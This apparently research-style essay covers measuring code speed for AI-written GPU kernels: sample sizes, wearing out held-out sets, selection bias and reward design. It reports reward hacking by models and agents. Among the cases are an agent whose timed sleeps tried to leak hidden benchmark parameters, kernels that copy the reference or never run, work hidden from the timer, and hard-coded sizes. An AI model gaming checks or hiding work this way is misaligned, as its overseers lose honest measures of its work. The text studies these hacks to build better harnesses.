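Chance could explain why none of the four shortcuts came back when Zhang and colleagues removed the input generator and exact dimensions from their prompts. If the original prompt led to a shortcut in one attempt out of five and the new prompt made no difference, four new attempts, one for each task, would all avoid shortcuts 41% of the time (0.8⁴). These tasks were also in the trial only because a shortcut had appeared, so a second attempt was likely to look better anyway. Rerunning the original prompt alongside the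 new one would have given a fair comparison.

Removing the dimensions also takes away information that models use to write faster code, as in the 64-channel kernel. A prompt could include the dimensions and leave out the values. The trial removed both, so it doesn't show whether hiding the values alone would have been enough.

### How many draws find an error

Suppose code gives a wrong answer on a fraction f of the inputs a generator produces. The chance that n independent draws include at least one such input is 1 − (1 − f)^n, the formula used earlier for shortcuts.

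| Share of inputs with wrong answers (f) | Chance that five draws find one | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When f is small, about 3/f draws give a 95% chance of including an input on which the code fails. If code passes n tests, the largest f that would still let it pass 5% of the time is roughly 3/n when n is large. Passing 300 tests therefore suggests that f is below about 1%. Passing KernelBench's five suggests only that f is below 45%.

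All these figures apply only to inputs from the generator. For the window-first search, f was zero on the visible generator and would have been close to 100% on ordinary random arrays. The all-or-nothing results that Ouyang and colleagues found for KernelBench fit the same pattern. When f is nearly always 0 or 1, one draw from each of 20 generators is far more informative than 20 draws from the same one.

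The number of draws needed also depends heavily on how the generator spreads sizes over a range. If it picks array lengths evenly between 1 and 1,000,000, only 0.1% of them will be below 1,000, so it would take about 3,000 draws to be 95% sure of testing even one array that small. If it instead picks evenly on a logarithmic scale, lengths from 100 to 1,000 are as common as lengths from 100,000 to 1,000,000. About half the draws would then be below 1,000, and five draws would have a 97% chance of including at least one.

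Deliberately including a known risk requires even fewer tests. Planting an earlier match in every array raised f for the window-first search from zero to 100%, so one test was enough. The same approach works for rows whose length isn't a multiple of four, or for a cluster with no members. Zhang and colleagues propose having a language model read each kernel, identify its assumptions about inputs, and write inputs that break them. They suggest this partly because their own four input versions are fixed, so a model could learn them. Random draws are still useful for catching errors that both the designers and the language model missed.

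### Average speed and rare slow inputs

One bad input is enough to reveal an error. Estimating average speed is harder when a few inputs take much longer than the rest, because the slow inputs have to appear in the sample about as often as they do in use.

Suppose that 999 inputs in 1,000 take 1 second and the other takes 1,000 seconds, so the rare input accounts for half of the total running time. New code runs twice as fast on the ordinary inputs and no faster on the rare ones, so its true speedup is 1.33. A benchmark with 100 random inputs has a 90% chance of containing no rare inputs, in which case it measures a speedup of 2. If it contains one, the old code takes 1,099 seconds and the new code 1,049.5, for a speedup of 1.05. No sample of 100 gives a result near 1.33.

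The number of draws needed for an average depends on how much running times vary. Let c be the standard deviation of the running time divided by its mean. To estimate the mean to within a fraction ε with 95% confidence, a benchmark needs about

n = (1.96 × c / ε)²

| Variation in running time (c) | Draws for an estimate within 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 1 | 384 |
| 15.8 (the example above) | about 96,000 |

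In the same example, 2,995 draws give a 95% chance of including at least one slow input. Estimating the average takes about 32 times as many draws.

Solvers for logical satisfiability may be worse, finishing most inputs in seconds and taking days on a few. If the chance of exceeding a time t falls only as 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite and the formula doesn't apply. The typical error of the average then shrinks with the cube root of the number of draws rather than the square root, so halving it takes eight times as many draws instead of four. A time limit for each input makes the variance finite but changes what the benchmark measures, as in the ParamILS experiment.

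Using the median speedup would not solve the problem. In the example it is 2, which is right for a typical input but wrong for the total time. If the benchmark's designers can recognise slow inputs in advance, they can time a few slow and a few ordinary inputs, then weight the results by how often each kind occurs. Ten of each would give a better estimate of the average than thousands of random draws.

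Testing on more inputs makes the measured speedup of one program more certain, but it doesn't show how good the model that wrote it is, because the same model can write programs of very different speeds. Budanaz and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B optimise the same text-search kernel 20 times under identical conditions, and the speedups ranged from 0.51 to 99.5 times. They calculate that comparing two agent setups on 40 tasks, with one attempt at each, can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.3 times for one model and 2.0 times for another. By the same formula, detecting a 10% difference would take about 290 tasks for the first model, whose results vary less, and 2,050 for the second.

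### How feedback wears out a held-out set

A task called versioned_distance_update calculates each number in an array from the one K places before it. K determines how much of the work can run in parallel, and the scoring tool kept K and the array's length secret. One Qwen3.8-27B agent tried to work out both values from the reported speedup by submitting code that slept for a time calculated from them. A speedup printed to three significant figures can carry about 10 bits, so without timing noise, two or three such reports could identify one length among a million.

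The attempt gained nothing because the final grade used new inputs from the second seed. The agent's final answer scored about 1. Kimi-K2.7 reached a speedup of 34.6 on the same task with code that adjusts how it splits the work to the K it receives.

An optimiser can also fit its code to hidden inputs without trying to. Suppose an agent has 100 independent changes to test. Each makes the code 1% faster on a random half of all inputs and 1% slower on the other half, so none helps on average. The agent tests every change on the same 20 hidden inputs and keeps those that seem to help. About 41 will seem to help, by roughly 0.2% each. Together they make the code about 9% faster on those 20 inputs but, on average, no faster on new ones. With 2,000 hidden inputs, the false gain would be about 0.9%.

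Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, analyse this problem for machine learning, where researchers often choose their next model after seeing how the last one did on held-out data. In one argument, they count the bits of feedback the researcher has received from that data. Suppose a test on previously unused held-out data would mislead with probability β. If earlier feedback amounts to k bits, it can have led the researcher to at most 2^k different tests, so the probability of a misleading result is at most 2^k × β.

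The same reasoning applies to speed tests. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 held-out inputs and its score is the share of them on which the new code is faster. For code chosen without feedback, the chance that the score is wrong by more than 10 percentage points is at most 2e^(−20), or about 4 in a billion. After 20 yes-or-no answers, this bound rises to 0.4%. After 28 it exceeds 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. Offsetting each further bit of feedback takes about 35 more inputs. This is a worst case, and a held-out set may last much longer in practice, but it shows why a harness should avoid reporting more digits than the agent needs.

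Dwork and colleagues also designed ways to reuse a held-out set more times. Their Thresholdout algorithm compares an average on data the researcher can see with the same average on held-out data. If the two are close, it only confirms this. If they differ, it returns a value with random noise added. The number of averages that can be safely checked this way grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the researcher overfits stays within a limit that grows with the square of that size. The guarantee covers averages of quantities between 0 and 1. Speedups have no upper limit, so a benchmark would have to cap them or use something like the share of inputs that ran faster.

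Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, suits speed scores better because it answers any yes-or-no question about the held-out data, such as whether the speedup on hidden inputs is at least 1.2. If the answer is nearly always yes, the whole series contains little information. For example, a series of 1,000 answers with at most five noes has about 8.3 trillion possible forms, which amounts to 43 bits instead of 1,000.

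Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt applied a similar idea to public leaderboards in 2015. Their method shows a new score only when an entry beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) explains that their guarantee also depends on how short a description of everything the leaderboard has revealed can be. On a speed leaderboard with a 5% margin, a score could change at most 47 times while rising from 1 to 10, however many programs the competitor submitted. However, competitors would learn nothing about improvements smaller than 5%, which are common in mature software.

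Removing all feedback would fully protect the held-out inputs, but agents would write slower code. When Budanaz and colleagues took away the scoring tool and allowed one submission, the agents used 1.69 times fewer tokens, and their code ran at 0.88 times the speed of code by agents with unlimited scores and submissions. When agents had the scoring tool, allowing unlimited submissions instead of one made no meaningful difference. So the agents benefited from feedback but didn't need it on the inputs that decided the final grade, which supports using two seeds.

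A generator can supply new inputs for every grading, so no set loses its value through reuse. Patterns in its inputs can still become known, as happened in ext_break_capture. Recorded inputs are more realistic, but their supply is limited, and each round of feedback makes them less useful as a held-out test.

### Choosing code from sample inputs

The computer scientists Rishi Gupta and Tim Roughgarden treat the choice of an algorithm as a learning problem. An engineer has a set of candidate algorithms and a sample of inputs from an unknown distribution, and picks the candidate that is fastest on the sample. They ask how large the sample must be for that candidate to be nearly the fastest on the whole distribution. If no run takes longer than H seconds and the engineer accepts an error of ε seconds, the sample has to grow in proportion to

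(H/ε)² × (d + ln(1/δ))

Here δ is the accepted chance of failure and d measures how varied the candidates are. For a fixed time limit and accuracy, the number of inputs needed therefore depends mainly on how varied the search's candidates can be. The figures below show how many inputs are needed to be 95% sure that every candidate's average time on the sample differs from its true average by no more than 5% of the time limit. They come from a standard bound for a finite number of candidates.

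| Candidates | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| One finished program | 738 |
| 1,000 tile settings | 2,120 |
| 1 million tile settings | 3,501 |
| Any program up to 10 kilobytes long | about 11 million |

Going from 1,000 settings to a million takes only 65% more inputs, which suggests that a modest sample is enough for a search over tile sizes, like AlphaEvolve's. It may not be enough for free-form code, because a program can contain a list of the sample inputs with a quick answer for each, and so look fast on all of them without being fast on anything else. The 11 million is a worst-case figure for judging code by the same inputs that the search used. The first row applies to the search's final program, whatever its length, if the 738 inputs are new and played no part in choosing it.

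## What changes when measured speed is used as a training reward?

Training a model on benchmark scores can make it regularly write programs whose measured speed is misleading, whereas optimising one program against a benchmark can produce only one such program.

The training method is reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes several answers to a task, the harness tests and times them, and a formula turns the results into rewards. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those with above-average rewards and less likely to write answers like the others. Two kernels that take the same time get the same reward, even if one is fast because of a better algorithm and the other is fast because every input in the benchmark happens to be positive.

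A rare shortcut can spread quickly during training. GRPO, a common training method, measures each reward in standard deviations from its group's average. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a hard task. Fifteen fail and score zero, and one copies the PyTorch reference and scores 1.3. The copy is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and would be even if it had scored 13, because the group's spread grows in proportion. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) explain the hacked kernels they saw from a small model this way. When the model couldn't write correct kernels, hacked ones were probably the only answers with a positive reward, so training reinforced them disproportionately. If each update raised the odds of a shortcut by 50%, one that began in 1% of answers would appear in more than half of them after 12 updates.

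### Why choosing the fastest candidate inflates its score

Scores also rise misleadingly when no model is looking for shortcuts, simply because someone keeps the fastest of many candidates. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Write the logarithm of a candidate's measured speedup as

X = G + W

G is the general part, which the candidate keeps on other workloads, and W is the part specific to the benchmark workload. Suppose G and W are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. A typical candidate is then no faster than the baseline.

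The variance of X is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20, so its standard deviation is 0.447. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The best candidate therefore has an X of about 2.51 × 0.447 = 1.12, a measured speedup of e^1.12, or about 3.1 times.

With independent normal parts, each part's expected share of X equals its share of the variance:

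E[G | X] = (0.04 / 0.20) × X = 0.2 × X

For the best candidate, this gives 0.224, so the speedup that carries over is only e^0.224, or 1.25.

| Candidates | Measured speedup of the best | Speedup that carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | 1.41 |

Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the measured speedup by 82% and the real speedup by 13%. Timing each candidate on more workloads helps more than generating more candidates. If the harness averaged X over 16 workloads and the workload-specific parts were independent, the best of 100 candidates would measure only 1.75, but 1.57 of that would carry over.

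Published results often report the fastest of several attempts. Kevin, a model trained by Baronio and colleagues, has an average speedup of 1.10 when the fastest correct kernel is chosen for each task from 16 attempts of eight turns each. The average for a single attempt is 0.40. Attempts without a correct kernel count as zero, so most of the difference need not come from overfitting.

Reinforcement learning selects for measured speed in every round, and each round starts from the coding habits that the previous one reinforced. If the workload never changes, training keeps rewarding habits that help only on that workload.

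### Shortcuts that do not depend on the inputs

Most of the shortcuts researchers describe from training would work on any inputs, so they are not workload overfitting. The small model in the Kevin project called PyTorch's own ReLU instead of writing a kernel. It also wrapped broken kernels in code that fell back on PyTorch, or inherited the whole reference program. Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger base model, QwQ-32B, and gave zero reward to any answer that contained PyTorch's neural network functions or the Python keywords "try", "except" or "pass". These stricter rules also stopped the stronger model from leaving compute-heavy convolutions in PyTorch and writing kernels only for the simple steps around them. Such rules are easy to apply, but they reject legitimate code that uses the forbidden words.

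KernelBench's harness also had a fault. It could give a new kernel memory that still held the reference implementation's output, so a kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass. The fix was to run the new kernel before the reference.

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 82 of 250 kernels from an early training run put work on additional queues that the timer didn't measure. This produced an overall 18-fold speedup, although the computation was no faster. Other answers returned an object that did its calculation only during the correctness check, after timing had ended. Some reduced the batch size or another dimension of the task, which changes the workload rather than fitting code to it.

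Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, tested how such hacks affect training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write Triton kernels, with up to three turns per task. One version of the training included a check that recorded which Triton kernels actually ran and marked an answer as incorrect if none did. Another version left the check out. They graded both models with the check on, using KernelBench's Level 2, and plotted three curves:

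- With the check in training, the share of answers that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch rose steadily.
- Without it, the same share stopped rising after about 50 steps, presumably because the model could earn rewards for kernels that never ran.
- With the check, the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch levelled off after about 100 steps.

The first two curves are good evidence that unchecked hacks can stop a model from learning real optimisation. The third curve has a different cause, which Liu and colleagues call lazy optimisation. The model learned to replace a trivial step and leave the slow ones to PyTorch. In one example, its kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time.

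They responded by adding a reward term for the share of GPU time spent in the model's kernels and discarding most answers with a low share. A slow kernel also takes up a large share, but this term can add at most 1 to the reward, while the speedup term can add up to 3. After the full training, 20.0% of the 8-billion-parameter model's Level 2 answers were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, compared with 5.6% before reinforcement learning.

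For a larger, 14-billion-parameter model, the share of hacked Level 2 answers fell from about 20% to 3% during training. Its share on Level 1 was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, an earlier model whose training required answers to contain the marker for a Triton kernel. AutoTriton sometimes wrote the marker but never called the kernel. The two models differ in other ways, but a check on which code runs is clearly harder to satisfy with unused code than a check on the answer's text.

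None of this tests whether the kernels work on other inputs. The check would catch a Triton version of GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut because it runs no kernel, but would miss the hinge loss kernel, which does run.

### Shortcuts that do

In the clearest reported case of workload overfitting during training, Li and colleagues found that some kernels cached results by the input's memory address and returned them when a later input had the same address. The values at that address had usually changed, so most of the cached results should have failed, but a few stayed within the permitted error.

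Fixed sizes are more common and harder to judge. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prints a kernel for multiplying a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. The kernel scales the rows, as other models' kernels do, and runs 73 times as fast as the code produced by PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile. But it hard-codes both dimensions as 4,096. Given an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, it would process only a quarter of the elements and use the wrong diagonal entry for nearly all of those. The kernel's wrapper could reject such an input, but the paper doesn't show it. Almost all of the speedup comes from scaling the rows, which is valid at every size, so reading the dimensions at run time would probably slow the kernel only slightly.

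Kevin wrote a more defensible example. On a three-dimensional convolution task, its first kernel had a speedup of 1.06. In the seventh turn, it fixed the filter's width at compile time, which let the compiler unroll three loops, and the speedup reached 1.93. A network's design normally fixes that width, so this kernel could keep its advantage on images of any size.

| Shortcut | Reported by | Workload overfitting? |
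|---|---|---|
| Copying PyTorch or falling back on it | Baronio and colleagues | No |
| Writing a kernel that never runs | Liu and colleagues | No |
| Hiding or delaying work during timing | Li and colleagues | No |
| Reducing the task's dimensions | Li and colleagues | No |
| Returning results stored by address | Li and colleagues | Yes |
| Writing array sizes into the kernel | Dai and colleagues | Yes, if other sizes occur in use |

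All four papers test their models on KernelBench-style tasks, but none reports timing a finished kernel at a shape other than the one it was written for. Baronio and colleagues tested on 100 tasks outside the training set, and Dai and colleagues removed training tasks that closely resembled KernelBench's. These precautions help test whether the model can optimise new programs, but they don't test whether each resulting program is fast on new inputs. Baronio and colleagues acknowledge that their speedups are accurate only for the specified dimensions on their H200 GPUs.

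Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same 250 tasks, which Dai and colleagues criticise as leakage. Li and colleagues did, however, time the kernels on four GPUs not used in training, where the median speedup was between 1.18 and 1.34, compared with 1.42 on the A100 used for training. The mean can rise even when the median falls. From the A100 to the H100, the mean rose from 3.12 to 3.85 while the median fell to 1.32. A single kernel with a speedup of 368 contributed about 1.5 of the 3.85.

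### Changing the inputs during training

If the harness draws new sizes and values in every round, a habit that suits only some workloads will be rewarded more in some rounds and less in others. In the illustration, W is then no longer a lasting advantage but noise that tends to cancel out.

The harness has to vary the inputs for each kernel, because varying the tasks isn't enough. Dai and colleagues trained on 6,000 different tasks, and their model still hard-coded array sizes. Each task came with one shape, so a kernel that handled only that shape wasn't penalised. The same limitation seems to apply to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, which describes 500 new training tasks, some made by changing the shapes and operations in KernelBench problems. The lab checks each kernel with several seeds, which change the input values but not the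 shapes.

Timing more shapes need not take longer. Li and colleagues time each candidate for 30 minutes at a single shape, so one candidate for each of 250 tasks takes 125 GPU-hours. They run the old and new code in random order, divide the measurements into seven groups and discard the result if the groups disagree too much. Timing ten shapes for three minutes each would take the same total time, and three minutes is still enough for thousands of runs of a kernel that takes a few milliseconds.

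Code usually earns a reward for speed only if its output is correct. Li and colleagues raised the number of random test inputs from five to 1,000 because they found five insufficient. Ouyang and colleagues had found no difference between five and 100 inputs, but they tested kernels from models that had not been trained against the check, and training can favour code that only just passes.

A strict gate also makes rewards rare, since a kernel with one small mistake scores the same as one that is nonsense. Partial credit can cause other problems. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded answers for compiling, the model produced kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct. When they weighted correctness and speedup equally, the model focused on correctness and explored faster code less. They settled on a reward of 0.3 points for correctness plus the speedup.

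### Turning running times into a reward

When the harness times code on several inputs, the way it combines the timings determines which code the training favours. For example, one kernel might have speedups of 10, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.7 on five inputs, while another has 1.4 on all of them.

| Reward | Uneven kernel | Even kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.86 | 1.4 |
| Geometric mean | 1.64 | 1.4 |
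| Total time, if the old code took equally long on each | 1.24 | 1.4 |
| Median | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Worst input | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The first two rewards would both teach the model to write the uneven kernel. The median ignores a single extreme gain, but it also ignores a serious slowdown on up to two of the five inputs. Scoring by the worst input prevents that, but it lets one noisy measurement decide the reward and discourages changes that greatly help common inputs while slightly slowing rare ones. If the designers know how often each input occurs, total time is the best choice. CUDA-L1's reward takes a median over groups of timing runs on the same workload, so it guards against noise but not against uneven speed across inputs.

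The harness can also withhold the reward for times faster than the hardware can achieve. KernelBench's enlarged ReLU task has to read and write a total of 12.9 gigabytes. An H100 that moves 3.35 terabytes per second needs at least 3.8 milliseconds for this, and PyTorch takes 6.97, so no kernel that does the full task on arbitrary inputs can have a speedup above about 1.8. The designers must calculate the limit from the work that the task requires, because a limit based on the reference program's arithmetic would reject the row-scaling kernel.

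Capping the reward reduces the incentive to produce extreme results. Liu and colleagues count any speedup above 3 as 3, and so does the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which also clips rewards more than 1.5 standard deviations from the recent average. Li and colleagues clip at 1.5 standard deviations too, but they justify the number by saying that a speedup of 1.5 is already significant, and speedup isn't measured in standard deviations. They also repeat any measurement of a speedup above 3 on a second GPU and have another language model inspect the code after a sudden jump in reward.

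A cap doesn't remove the advantage of a shortcut that is still the fastest answer in its group. It also gives the model no reason to prefer an honest speedup of 73 to one of 3. Dai and colleagues go further and use only four rewards: −1 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct one, 2 if it takes over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 if it also beats torch.compile by that margin. They compared this with using the speedup over torch.compile directly:

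| Reward used in training | Correct | Faster than torch.compile | Average speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| Four levels | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

A reward that gave no extra credit for large speedups led to larger speedups than a reward based on the speedup itself. Dai and colleagues attribute this to noisy timings and to easy tasks dominating the speedup reward. They also instructed the model to keep improving the code after it reached the minimum speedup, so the reward was not its only encouragement to go further. The comparison used only fixed shapes, and a shortcut that saved 6% of the running time could still earn the full reward.

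Requiring a gain over torch.compile matters because ordinary PyTorch is a weak baseline. On Level 2, 25.6% of answers from Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model were at least 1.2 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, but only 1.9% reached that speedup over torch.compile.

Whatever the reward, the final evaluation needs tasks and inputs not used in training or in choosing between saved versions of the model, since repeated feedback can lead to overfitting even to a held-out set. Holding out tasks leaves fewer for training. Baronio and colleagues held back 20 KernelBench tasks and had to construct another 80.

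### Noise and useful specialisation

Varying the input shapes makes rewards noisier, because a kernel may score well only because it was timed on an easy shape. The harness can remove much of this noise by giving every kernel in a group the same shapes, so that an easy shape helps them all. Some noise remains because some kernels suit the chosen shapes better than others. This slows learning, but a fixed workload also favours some kernels over others, and it rewards the same kinds every time.

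A more serious objection is that varied sizes can penalise specialisation that users want. A model trained on them might learn to write general code even for a program that only uses one shape. To avoid this, the task can state the target domain and draw inputs only from it. A matrix multiplication task could fix N and K and vary M, as FlashInfer-Bench does, and the model could still build N and K into its kernel without losing reward. For the convolution that Kevin optimised, the task could fix the filter width and vary the image size.

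I expect this would work best if training included both tasks that permit one shape and tasks that permit many, because reading the stated domain would then help the model. Someone still has to choose the domain, and a wrong choice would train the model for the wrong workload.

None of these five projects compared a model trained on fixed workloads with one trained on varied workloads. The closest experiments change the hacking check or the reward formula but keep each task's shape fixed. A direct comparison would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks with the same total timing budget, giving one copy a single shape per task and the other new shapes in every round. Timing both copies' finished kernels on the training shapes and on new shapes from the stated domain would show how much of each speedup carries over to new shapes, and how much speed on the fixed shapes is lost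 by training on varied ones.
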